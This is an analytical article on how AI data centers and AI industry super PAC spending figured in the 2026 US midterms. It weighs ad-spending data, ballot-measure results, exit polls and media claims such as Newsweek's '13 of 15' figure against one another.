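Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "a fraud, plain and simple". Democrats wanted a law requiring data centers to pay. The Associated Press' *Data center bill falls short in Senate as lawmakers take final votes* (2026) cited a competing bill by Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, that would direct the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to write binding rules for large customers. John Thune, the Republican leader, replied that Democrats just wanted to deny his party a win in an election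 year.

Husted claimed that his bill was the only available path that would "lower electricity prices", but it gave regulators two years to act and let them refuse, so it could not have reduced anyone's costs before the election. It was meant to prevent future charges. Still, "fraud" is hard to accept as a description of its contents, since nearly every House Democrat had just voted for it. The bill was modest enough for almost anyone to support, but most Senate Democrats would not let it pass because they knew it could help Husted keep his seat.

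Congress then left Washington for October without passing any law on the subject. By then, a huge project planned for federal land in southeastern Ohio dominated Ohio's Senate race, according to The Times Leader's *Data centers front and center in Ohio Senate race* (2026). Candidates had barely noticed the issue a year earlier, according to Gearino's *'Pitchfork Populism' Over Data Centers Rattles Ohio's U.S. Senate Race* (2026). Five days before the election, Kasler (2026) summarized Husted's and Brown's positions on the main national issues in *2026 race for U.S. Senate in Ohio*, and her headline listed data centers ahead of the war in Iran and immigration.

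## Advertising and outside money

Advertising is a stricter test than websites of whether AI was a major issue, because a campaign pays for every airing.

### Data center ads through August

From January to August 2026, campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on ads that mentioned data centers in races for governor, the House and the Senate, according to an NPR report carried by MPR News. Over $22 million supported Republicans and over $21 million supported Democrats, though Democrats ran almost twice as many different ads, 127 to 67. NPR analyzed records from AdImpact, a company that tracks political ads and estimates their cost.

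For comparison, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that studies political advertising, put all ad spending for the same offices at just under $3 billion. About 1.5% of that went to ads that mentioned data centers. The share was highest in races for governor, which of the three offices has the most power over data centers.

| Office | All ad spending, January 2025 to 9 August 2026 | Ads mentioning data centers, January to August 2026 | Share |
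|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | $1,312 million | about $32 million | 2.4% |
| House | $709 million | about $8 million | 1.1% |
| Senate | $965 million | about $5.3 million | 0.5% |
| All three | $2,985 million | over $45 million | 1.5% |

These percentages are approximate because the figures behind them cover different periods. Wesleyan's total starts a year earlier and includes the 2025 races for governor in New Jersey and Virginia, which makes the data center share look too small. NPR's figure ends about three weeks later, in August, which makes the share look too large.

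NPR also counted the full cost of any ad that mentioned data centers, however briefly. In August, a group called Believe in Wisconsin spent $634,795 on an ad for David Crowley that said he would lower costs, make housing affordable and stop data centers from driving up energy bills. The $45 million includes all of that money, although only one of the ad's three promises was about data centers.

The two parties spent nearly equal amounts largely because of Georgia. Outside the state, Democrats spent considerably more than Republicans. More than half of the Republican money went to Georgia, where the race for governor drew $12.8 million in spending on such ads, the most of any contest. Six of the nine ads in that race attacked Burt Jones, the lieutenant governor, who lost a June runoff for the Republican nomination. They brought up data centers as part of a case that he was corrupt.

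AdImpact's staff applied a narrower test, reviewing each ad and tagging it with up to three issues, so a passing mention of data centers may not earn a tag. By late August, ads they had tagged for data centers had aired more than 15,000 times on broadcast, at a cost of $7.6 million, according to AdImpact's *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026). That is about a sixth of NPR's total. Democrats accounted for 73% of the spending and Republicans for 26%, perhaps because the staff tagged the Georgia attacks as ads about corruption.

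Data centers ranked 43rd of the 78 issues that AdImpact tracked, between foreign policy and fundraising. About two weeks earlier, the Washington Post had found that more candidates' websites mentioned AI and data centers than manufacturing or race.

The number of ads was rising fast. NPR counted a handful of mentions in January's ads, 62 in June, more than 110 in July and about 164 in August. About four-fifths of the 15,000 airings AdImpact recorded were in July and August. Some of this increase was seasonal, since campaigns advertise more on almost every subject as an election approaches.

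### What the other ads were about

Researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project also watched television ads and recorded the issues in each one. They reported the results as shares of airings, so an ad that aired 500 times counted 500 times. In House and Senate races from January 2025 to 2 August 2026, neither AI nor data centers was among the 15 most common issues for either party.

| Ads supporting | Most common issue | "Police / Racial Violence" | 15th issue |
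|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Democrats | Police / Racial Violence, 30.5% | 30.5% (1st) | Veterans, 11.5% |
| Senate Republicans | Immigration, 37.7% | 36.1% (2nd) | Incarceration / Sentencing, 8.8% |
| House Democrats | Cost of living, 36.2% | 25.3% (4th) | Education / Schools, 12.2% |
| House Republicans | Immigration, 40.2% | 24.0% (5th) | Gun Control, 9.0% |

This appears to reverse Gizmodo's headline that AI was more talked-about than racism, but "Police / Racial Violence" is a broad label. The Wesleyan Media Project says Democrats often used these ads to criticize overreach by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), while Republicans promised to support the police or accused opponents of wanting to defund them. Many of the ads would not count as entries on racism if the same words appeared on a website. Israel and cryptocurrency, which also ranked below AI in the Post's count, are missing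 from all four of Wesleyan's lists.

The tables have other limits as a measure of AI's importance. They leave out digital and streaming ads, as well as races for governor, where campaigns and groups spent about 70% of the data center money in NPR's analysis. The figures stop before the August increase, and because they are cumulative, the many months when almost nobody ran ads about data centers lower the average.

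The categories are also a problem because they were fixed in advance. Researchers could have recorded an ad about data centers and electric bills under "Energy Policy", "Cost of living" or "Business", all of which are on the Democratic lists. If data centers had no category of their own, they could not have appeared in the tables. But the spending figures suggest that the tables don't omit a major issue. Ads that mentioned data centers accounted for only about 1% of House spending and about 0.5% of Senate spending, far below the level an issue needed to make any of the lists.

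The cost of living and taxes were still the top issues in federal races in mid-October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). The project's *Discussion of Government Ethics Peaks in 2026, Driven by Pro-Democratic Advertising* (2026) found that 30% of pro-Democratic airings in Senate races between 7 September and 11 October mentioned government ethics, up from 2% two years earlier.

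The Washington Post also analyzed campaign ads and reported in October that they were "all about the economy" (quoted in Political Wire's *Key Takeaways from Midterm Campaign Advertising*, 2026). The two Post findings don't contradict each other, because an ad that blames data centers for high electric bills is partly about the economy. They suggest that candidates who listed AI as a separate subject on their websites often presented it in their ads as another reason for the high cost of living.

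Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) uses "AI ads" to mean ads that campaigns generated or enhanced with AI tools, whatever their subject. The researchers had found at least 164 of them by early September, which happens to match NPR's count of data center mentions for August. The headline of a mid-October release put spending on AI ads at $137 million, apparently by the same definition. That sum would include an AI-generated ad about immigration but not an ordinary filmed ad about data centers.

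### The autumn increase

Spending on the issue rose sharply after the primaries. Three days before the vote, Otterbein and Thompson (2026) used AdImpact's data to report in *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* that campaigns and outside groups had spent $173 million on data center ads during the general election. Democrats spent $140 million of it, five times the Republicans' $28 million, and independents spent $5 million. In NPR's earlier analysis, the two parties had spent almost equal amounts.

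*How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026) gives AdImpact's final total for the whole cycle as more than $12 billion, so the $173 million would be about 1.4% of it. That share understates how prominent the issue was in the autumn, because the total also covers the primaries and all of 2025.

Wesleyan's running totals allow a fairer comparison. Total ad spending was just under $3 billion on 9 August. It reached $4 billion by 21 September, according to Udoma's *2026 midterm elections on track for record political ad spending, report finds* (2026), and passed $7 billion in late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). Advertisers therefore spent roughly $4 billion in the eleven weeks after 9 August. Data center ads, at $173 million, would be about 4% of that. The estimate is crude because some states had not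 finished their primaries by 9 August and the data center figure includes at least one state legislative race. But it suggests that the issue's share of advertising more than doubled after the summer.

Greenwood reports that Democratic ads on data centers and corruption increased in the general election, while housing and ICE, both popular in the party's primary ads, faded. Trump remained one of the party's top three issues, appearing in 18% of its general-election broadcast airings. Unless data centers were also in the top three, they appeared in fewer than about one in five airings.

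About $95 million, or 55% of the money, went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. Texas came fifth with more than $11 million. The Post had found AI on candidates' websites in at least 45 states, so a voter outside those five could easily have had a candidate who wrote about data centers without ever seeing an ad about them.

An issue can be major in a campaign without dominating the candidate's ads. Even in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown made data centers a central theme, most Democratic advertising was probably about something else. Otterbein and Thompson put Democratic spending on data center ads in the state at nearly $28 million for the general election, and Republican spending at zero. By Wesleyan's figures, Brown's side spent about $84 million on all ads in the Senate race alone in the four weeks from 28 September to 25 October.

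Some small contests had heavy spending. In one state legislative race in the Philadelphia suburbs, the two parties spent more than $4 million on data center ads, split about evenly. That total rivaled those in some of the country's top races for governor and the Senate. Residents of Montgomery County, in the same region, had rebelled against a planned cluster of data centers.

#### Ads in favor of data centers

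When Axios asked AdImpact for ads that made an overtly positive case for data centers, the company could not identify any. Yet AdImpact's own August article had described a positive spot in which the Infrastructure Alliance of Texas linked the growth of data centers to Governor Greg Abbott. Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026), a story from the climate news site DeSmog, reported that a pro-AI group had spent at least $2.54 million on television ads in Ohio.

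AdImpact may have searched only for ads that supported or opposed a candidate. In any case, the group spent far less defending data centers than others spent attacking them. Its $2.54 million was about a tenth of what Democrats spent on data center ads in Ohio, and equal to about 1.5% of the national total.

### Digital ads from more than 700 campaigns

The Absecon Group, a public affairs and political strategy firm, found 717 campaigns that had run ads mentioning data centers in 2026 on Google's platforms, including YouTube, or on Meta's, which include Facebook and Instagram. The campaigns were for offices ranging from the US Senate to county commissions and city councils (Greenwood, 2026, *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads*).

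Of the 685 campaigns that took a clear position, 636 criticized data centers or called for more regulation, and 10 defended them. One of the critics, Perry Johnson, who lost the Republican primary for governor of Michigan, ran an ad calling for a moratorium on data centers in the state.

Greenwood's count of 342 Democrats, 236 Republicans and 58 others almost certainly covers only the critical campaigns, because it adds up to 636, the number of critics. Greenwood appears to present it as a breakdown of all 717 campaigns. If it does cover only the critics, 37% of them were Republican. In the Post's website count, Republicans made up only 16% of the candidates who mentioned data centers.

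Differences in scope and timing could explain the gap between the two counts. Absecon included local offices, and a Republican running for county commission may be freer to attack a data center than one running for Congress with Trump's support. Absecon's analysis also came out in September, after several prominent Republicans had turned against data centers.

The count of 717 campaigns is weak support for the 40% figure because it can't be converted into a share of races. An election year has a very large number of local contests, and Absecon does not appear to have used that number as a base. Most of the campaigns also spent less than $500 on these ads, which makes the ads only a slightly stronger sign of commitment than a paragraph on a website.

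The ads cost about $3.26 million in total, and the top five spenders accounted for 43% of it. Brown's campaign spent the most, at $437,238. The other 712 campaigns spent an average of about $2,600 each. Absecon's count is therefore most useful as evidence of how widely the issue had spread. It is also a minimum, since it leaves out television and every other digital platform.

### The AI industry's super PACs

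AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the midterms, mostly to influence who would write the rules for AI. By mid-July, AI-focused super PACs had spent $43.3 million on congressional races, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), which used figures from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign money. By the end of August, all campaigns and groups together had spent less than a third of that amount on House and Senate ads that mentioned data centers.

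The largest group, Leading the Future, gets most of its money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It opposes policies that it believes would stifle innovation or help China overtake the United States in AI, and it favors national standards over separate state laws. By mid-July it had raised more than $75 million and spent $23.5 million on dozens of races. According to Ecarma's *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (2026), it works through affiliated super PACs, one backing Democrats and another backing Republicans.

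Its main opponent is Public First, whose affiliated super PACs had spent $16.6 million on congressional races. Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, which opposes federal efforts to block state AI laws unless adequate federal safeguards replace them. Both sides say they want federal rules, so they disagree mainly about how strict those rules should be and whether states may act first.

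The AI super PACs' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who had co-sponsored New York's law on the safety of frontier models. Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic spent more than $23 million for and against him in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat. If that sum covers the same kinds of spending as the $43.3 million that AI super PACs spent on congressional races, about half of their money went to this one contest.

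Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly. Lasher had also co-sponsored the AI law, but the industry did not target him in the same way. Supporters of the law could have chosen either man, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters in the district wanted AI regulation.

#### Did their ads mention AI?

Some ads discussed AI, including an early one against Bores, which argued that laws like New York's would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". But most did not, as The Texas Tribune had found in April.

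Most voters wanted more regulation of AI, so super PACs that opposed strict rules had little reason to mention it in their ads. An ad about crime or taxes could help elect an ally just as well, and the win could still be used to discourage critics. Molly White, an independent researcher who criticizes the tech industry, told NPR that the groups mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates who might support stricter rules, and that they could use a victory as a threat.

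Coding messages by issue can miss much of AI's influence on a campaign. If an AI super PAC runs an ad about crime, a researcher will correctly record it as an ad about crime, even though the donors paid for it because of AI. The size of donations is also an imperfect guide to that influence. Andreessen Horowitz was the largest donor in the midterms as of May, according to a New York Times report cited by Semafor, but the firm also has interests in cryptocurrency, so not all of its political money was about AI.

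Support from one of these groups also did not reliably show where a candidate stood on AI. Leading the Future funded a political committee that backed Byron Donalds, a Republican, for governor of Florida. Wesleyan Media Project reported that Public First Action had spent $2.5 million promoting Donalds too. If that is correct, he had support from two groups with opposing aims.

Build American AI, a nonprofit with ties to Leading the Future, was more open about its subject. In late August it had about $50 million on hand and announced a campaign for data centers that would begin in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Ecarma quotes one of its social media posts, which said "Data centers are not evil" and called them "job providers". The $50 million could pay for a lot of advertising, but it had not yet been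 spent. As a nonprofit of this type, the group does not have to name its donors.

### A comparison with pro-Israel spending

The Post found that more candidates listed AI and data centers on their websites than listed Israel, but spending in the Michigan Senate primary gives a different impression of the two issues. The United Democracy Project, the main super PAC of the pro-Israel lobbying group AIPAC, spent $30.5 million there on ads for Haley Stevens between mid-June and 9 August, according to Wesleyan. Campaigns & Elections' *5 Ad Buys Worth Watching This Cycle* put the super PAC's total in the primary at $32 million.

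This group spent $30.5 million in one primary, more than Leading the Future had spent on dozens of races by mid-July. That was equal to about two-thirds of national spending by the end of August on ads that mentioned data centers in races for governor, the House and the Senate. It made up 40% of all ad spending in the Michigan Senate race during those weeks.

The United Democracy Project spent another $2.3 million in Missouri's 1st congressional district to attack Cori Bush, a former member of Congress, and support Wesley Bell, who beat her. Both races could have no entry on Israel in a count of issue pages, even though a pro-Israel group was among the most important participants.

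Candidates may leave an issue off their websites because it matters so much. Israel divided Democrats, and a candidate who published a clear position risked losing voters on one side or attracting a well-funded opponent from the other. Attacking data centers was safer for most candidates because large majorities opposed having one nearby. The number of websites that mention an issue can therefore depend on how safe it is to raise as well as how important it is.

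Stevens lost despite the group's spending in Michigan. That spending shows how much the group's donors cared about the outcome, but it doesn't measure voters' concern about Israel.

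## What the November results show

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and many of the Republicans they beat had supported data centers. On the same day, voters in dozens of towns and counties restricted or rejected data centers. Some writers treated the two results as one event. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, wrote that voters had fought back against tech oligarchs. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, drew on a tracker of the local votes and a large collection of polls to reach a more modest conclusion, that the midterms were an affordability election and data centers were the part voters could see.

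### The candidates

In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Jon Husted by about five points after months of advertisements about Husted's record on data centers. But Amy Acton, a Democrat, also beat Vivek Ramaswamy in the race for governor, so Husted's record can't fully explain the Republican losses in the state.

In South Carolina, Senator Darline Graham lost to Annie Andrews, whose ads called her "Data Center Darline". Newsweek described the result as one of the night's most shocking. The ads portrayed Graham as a puppet of President Trump who cared more about his data center than about her constituents' living expenses. Because they combined attacks over Trump, the data center and living expenses, the result can't show which of them worked.

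Texas had the most surprising set of results. Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott, James Talarico won the Senate race, and Clayton Tucker became the first Democrat since 1986 to win election as agriculture commissioner. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that data centers featured prominently in Democratic platforms all the way down the Texas ballot. Tucker said his pledge to fight them had been critical to his victory, because ranchers everywhere were afraid for their water. He may be right about his own race, but the most likely explanation for three Democrats winning statewide offices together in Texas is something that helped all Democrats.

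Republicans who had turned against data centers lost too. Abbott lost three months after halting approvals of new grid connections. In Wisconsin, Tom Tiffany lost to the man he had called "Data Center David Crowley". In Pennsylvania, Stacy Garrity, who wanted a moratorium, lost to Josh Shapiro, who had stopped short of one, as Democrats took full control of the state government. Voters may have doubted such recent converts, and all three might have lost by more if they hadn't changed their positions.

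Newsweek's account of how the issue affected the election omits three candidates closely identified with it: Abdul El-Sayed and William Lawrence in Michigan, and Byron Donalds in Florida. For a fair tally, reporters would choose the races before the vote and report all of them, because in hindsight they tend to remember the cases that fit. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press story, named five states where Democrats had taken the governorship from Republicans: Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa. Florida was not among them, though the AP had called only 34 of the 36 races for governor.

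Of those 34 winners, 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions on data centers, and only 12 supported a ban or moratorium, according to Data Center Watch, a project of the security consultancy 10a Labs. The figure of 32 is weaker evidence than it seems that supporting stricter rules won votes, because by November so many candidates in both parties supported them that most of the losers probably did too.

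### Forty-six of 47 ballot measures

The local ballot measures are much clearer because they were only about data centers. Lundry counted 47 of them in 10 states, including 21 in Ohio. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes across all 47.

In February, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centers. Residents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the ballot. The developer's deal reportedly fell through over the summer, but voters still overturned all four with about 80% of the vote. Voters in Ashville, Ohio, rejected their village's agreement for two data centers and a gas plant by a similar margin. In Alhambra, a California city of 80,000, 83% voted to keep the city's ban on data centers, with some ballots still uncounted.

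The type of question affected the margin.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restricting side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| Procedural rule that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
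| Conditions on a tax break | 1 | 87% |

The side seeking restrictions lost only in Harwood, North Dakota. The proposed rule there would have made large industrial projects go through an outside review and a public hearing, and roughly three-quarters of the 430 people who voted turned it down. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, where adopting zoning was the only way to get a say over a planned data center, the measure passed with 53%. Some no voters there may have disliked zoning rather than supported the data center, so the procedural measures are a poor guide to opinion on data centers.

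Other counts differ slightly, but they also show the anti-data center side winning the great majority of measures. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported the day after the election that the side had won 39 of 41. Two days later, the elections site Ballotpedia counted 40 of 41, a figure cited in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Some of the difference comes from what each list includes. Lundry's tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), drew on county election offices and local reporting as well as Ballotpedia.

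A measure reaches the ballot because residents organize or a council expects support, so these towns were not a random sample, and places that wanted a data center are likely to be missing. The average measure drew only about 5,500 votes. Voters also gave up very little by marking "no", since they were already filling in a ballot and could still vote for a senator who supported a data center. The results therefore show which side people took but not how much the issue affected their other votes.

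### Thirteen of 15 defeated House Republicans

Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the morning after the election were AI "boosters" on its scorecard. They were Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania, Gabe Evans, Mariannette Miller-Meeks, Zach Nunn, Ann Wagner, Thomas Kean Jr., Mike Carey, Brian Fitzpatrick, Ryan Mackenzie, Scott Perry, Jen Kiggans, Bryan Steil and Derrick Van Orden. Newsweek concluded that the incumbents with the most pro-AI records were the most likely to lose.

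The scorecard runs from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster) and covers data centers and four other subjects. Newsweek used votes, public statements and the bills that members sponsored, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary by the news site Newsroom America.

A booster may therefore not want more data centers. Republicans averaged 4.4 on national security and Democrats 3.9, mainly because both parties want to compete with China. A Republican could get a high overall score because of national security while being lukewarm about data centers. The headline of Newsweek's article is about data centers, but the figure of 13 out of 15 concerns AI as a whole.

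Newsweek wrote that "two of the five incumbent Republican senators" who lost, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two of five is 40%. The 60% probably includes Graham, whom Newsweek mentioned next, because of the money she received from AI interests rather than her score. Ashley Hinson of Iowa, one of the two boosters Newsweek named, was a House member running for the Senate, so she shouldn't have been counted as an incumbent senator. Husted was therefore the only sitting senator Newsweek identified as a defeated booster.

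#### What 13 of 15 would look like by chance

The House figure is arithmetically correct but lacks a comparison. Republicans lost seats across the country, and most Republicans leaned toward AI. If nearly all Republicans in competitive seats were AI boosters, nearly all of those who lost would be boosters even if no voter cared about AI.

One can calculate the chance of such a result by assuming that 15 Republicans lost for reasons unrelated to AI, so that each loser was as likely to be a booster as any other Republican in a similar seat.

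| Boosters among Republicans in similar seats | Expected boosters among 15 losers | Chance of 13 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9 | 3% |
| 70% | 10.5 | 13% |
| 80% | 12 | 40% |
| 90% | 13.5 | 82% |

Newsweek's article does not give the true share. If it was 60%, 13 of 15 is more than a bad year for Republicans would explain, but if it was 80% or more, 13 of 15 is about what to expect in such a year.

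The same 13 losses could even mean that boosters did better than other Republicans. If there were 50 Republicans in competitive seats and 45 of them were boosters, the boosters would have lost 13 of 45 races, or 29%, and the other Republicans 2 of 5, or 40%.

A proper test would include every House Republican who ran for reelection, whether they won or lost, and would use each member's data center score instead of the overall rating. It would compare members whose districts voted similarly in the 2024 presidential election. Changes in vote share would be more informative than wins and losses, because a member in a safe seat can lose a lot of support and still win.

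The location of the projects could help separate the effect of data centers from the national swing. Politico had found data centers planned or under construction in 40 of 69 competitive districts. If support for data centers cost Republicans votes, Republicans who backed them should have lost more ground than Republican skeptics in districts with projects, and the gap should have been smaller elsewhere. If voters were mainly angry about Trump and prices, both groups should have lost about the same amount in both kinds of district. Advertising would complicate the comparison, since voters can see an ad about data centers without living near one, but the comparison would still be far better evidence than a list of candidates who lost.

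Seven of the 13 on Newsweek's list came from Pennsylvania, Ohio and Wisconsin, where campaigns spent heavily on data center ads. But those states also have some of the country's most competitive elections, and Republicans would expect to lose seats there in any bad year, so the states on the list don't settle the matter either.

### How many votes turned on data centers

Voters themselves gave very different answers about the importance of data centers, depending on the question.

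| Survey | What voters said about AI data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, direct question | Candidates' positions influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| NBC exit poll | A crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress | 56% |
| TrueDot, after a yes-or-no question | Candidates' positions influenced their vote | 33% |
| AP Voter Poll | Crucial | about 25% |
| NBC exit poll | Crucial | 23% |
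| TrueDot | Most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| NBC poll, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% |

The 56% is the strongest evidence that the issue mattered. But NBC's question let voters call as many issues major as they liked, and more of them said this of government corruption (about 90%), the cost of living (89%), the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%). NBC also combined "AI and data centers" in one item, as the Washington Post did when it looked at candidates' websites, so its figure can't show how many voters were thinking about AI itself.

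An experiment by TrueDot suggests that asking voters how much an issue influenced their vote exaggerates its influence. In late October, the company surveyed 1,952 registered voters, split at random into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said a lot or some. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said a lot or some, a 24-point drop that came from giving people an easy way to say no.

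OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and had an obvious interest in a low number. But the survey's finding that 3% called data centers their most important issue, 14th of 15 issues, matches NBC's independent poll. The random split is also hard to bias, since both halves came from the same sample. However, the question allowed only one answer, so the 3% excludes anyone who cared a great deal about data centers but slightly more about inflation.

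Voters also put other subjects first in the AP Voter Poll, which surveyed about 80,000 of them in all 50 states. About 4 in 10 named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

Reason offered two arguments against dismissing data centers because of the 3%. It wrote that nobody would have named them as a top issue in 2024, and that many voters who chose the cost of living were partly angry about electricity prices. The first point is fair, though the growth started from almost nothing. The second is probably true of some voters, since higher bills were the most common worry about data centers in TrueDot's survey. But inflation had been the top concern in YouGov's tracking of voters since 2022, well before data centers became unpopular, so most of the anger about prices would have existed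 without them.

#### Opponents of data centers who voted Republican

Opposition was broad enough to hurt a party. In exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, including 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans. NBC published the same 76% figure, but this may not be independent confirmation, because the two networks have shared exit poll interviews in past elections.

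CBS reported that opposition to data centers benefited Democratic candidates, because most people who opposed them voted for Democrats. But most opponents would have voted for Democrats even if the issue changed no votes, because 87% of Democrats were opposed, compared with 62% of Republicans. If equal numbers from each party had turned out and all had voted for their own party, about 58% of opponents would still have voted Democratic. CBS also found that Republicans who didn't want a data center nearby voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

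In Talking Points Memo, four survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts argued that the Democratic sweep and the rejection of data centers were related. Their main evidence is an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed local construction. This suggests that a party could lose votes by supporting data centers, but an August question about construction can't show that this happened in November. The researchers wrote only that Republicans' ties to the AI industry "may have contributed" to the losses.

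Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters in a Hart Research exit poll publicized by Climate Power, an advocacy group (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). The value of that advantage depends on how many people choose a candidate because of the issue.

Reason cited one piece of contrary evidence, an analysis of ad data posted after the election, which found that Democrats who featured data centers prominently in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. Shortly before the vote, operatives in both parties had told the New York Post that the message was performing poorly. Reason suggested that it became less effective because Republicans had started saying the same thing. Another possible explanation is that Democrats used it most in difficult places such as Ohio, where they would have done worse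 than Democrats elsewhere with any message.

By then, the AP reported, campaigns had spent more than $380 million on television ads mentioning data centers, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one. That is more than twice the $173 million Axios had reported for the general election. The larger sum probably includes primary ads and passing mentions, but it suggests that advertising increased more after the quiet summer than Axios's figure implied.

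### Worry about AI itself

Far more Americans were uneasy about AI than voted because of it. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, reported that 53% of adults were extremely or very concerned about AI's impact on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier.

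But on the eve of the election, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) described another AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. The results are compatible, because a person can fear that AI will end badly and still choose a candidate based on grocery prices, particularly if neither candidate has a believable plan for AI.

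When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centers, more of them likewise chose higher electricity bills (23%) than harms from AI (15%). Another result suggests that part of the anger had little to do with either, as 28% said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the data centers themselves. Stephanie Hollist had given much the same explanation for her June victory over the president of the Utah Senate.

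### The AI super PACs' record

AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent a combined $250 million on the midterms. By the morning after the election, they had lost nine of the 12 competitive races with a declared winner, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

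Most of that money came from cryptocurrency companies. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts crypto's share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. The crypto groups spent $64 million trying to stop Brown in Ohio, so his victory was a far bigger defeat for them than for the AI groups.

White's analysis also explains why both industries could claim success. Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC, advertised a win rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A group can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who would win anyway.

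The AI groups mostly avoided competitive races in the autumn. The Intercept found that just 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future and Public First, the two main networks, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million in the bank. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) attributes the change of tactics to a backlash in both parties.

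*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Graham, the South Carolina candidate on whom the groups spent the most in the general election, lost, as did most of the other Republicans they supported. Public First, a rival group with its own candidates and donors, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it had an interest in reading them that way. Republicans without AI money also lost in large numbers, and the AI super PACs' spending in November was too small and too concentrated to show whether it hurt the candidates they supported.

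Their biggest success was still the defeat of Alex Bores in June, which kept a critic out of Congress. But Bores told The Intercept that Leading the Future's campaign against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

### What the winners and the industry promised

On 5 November, two days after the vote, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it develops data centers and asked governments at every level to write "clear rules for how the industry builds". The Data Center Coalition, an industry association, agreed that developers had to work harder to earn trust. Its representative Dan Diorio expected winners who had promised moratoriums to try to enact them, but warned of "real world consequences", including lost tax revenue for towns that might have hosted the projects.

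Most of the winners would not take office until January, so by early December they had little more than plans. Crowley had opposed any moratorium in the primary but supported one by the end of the campaign. After his victory, he discussed milder ideas with the AP: making developers disclose their water and energy use, requiring community support for a project, and protecting households from the cost. He had also promised to abolish Wisconsin's sales tax exemption for data centers, which would be much easier now that Democrats had won full control of the state's government.

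Hinojosa had called for Texas to halt new approvals until the legislature could pass restrictions, and as governor she would have some power to make that happen. Talarico wanted to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, but as a US senator he will have no vote on state taxes. The research group Good Jobs First expects the exemption to cost close to $3.3 billion.

CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026) reported that technology analysts expected the new Democratic governors to slow construction. In Washington, Democrats would control the committees and the agenda, but the AP noted that Trump could stall any federal crackdown.

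Some Democrats had started thinking about the 2028 presidential election before the midterms were over. On 30 October, Mills and Curi's *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (2026) described the party as turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry. Two weeks later, a Democratic political group began a project to work out how the party should respond to voters' concerns about AI, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026).

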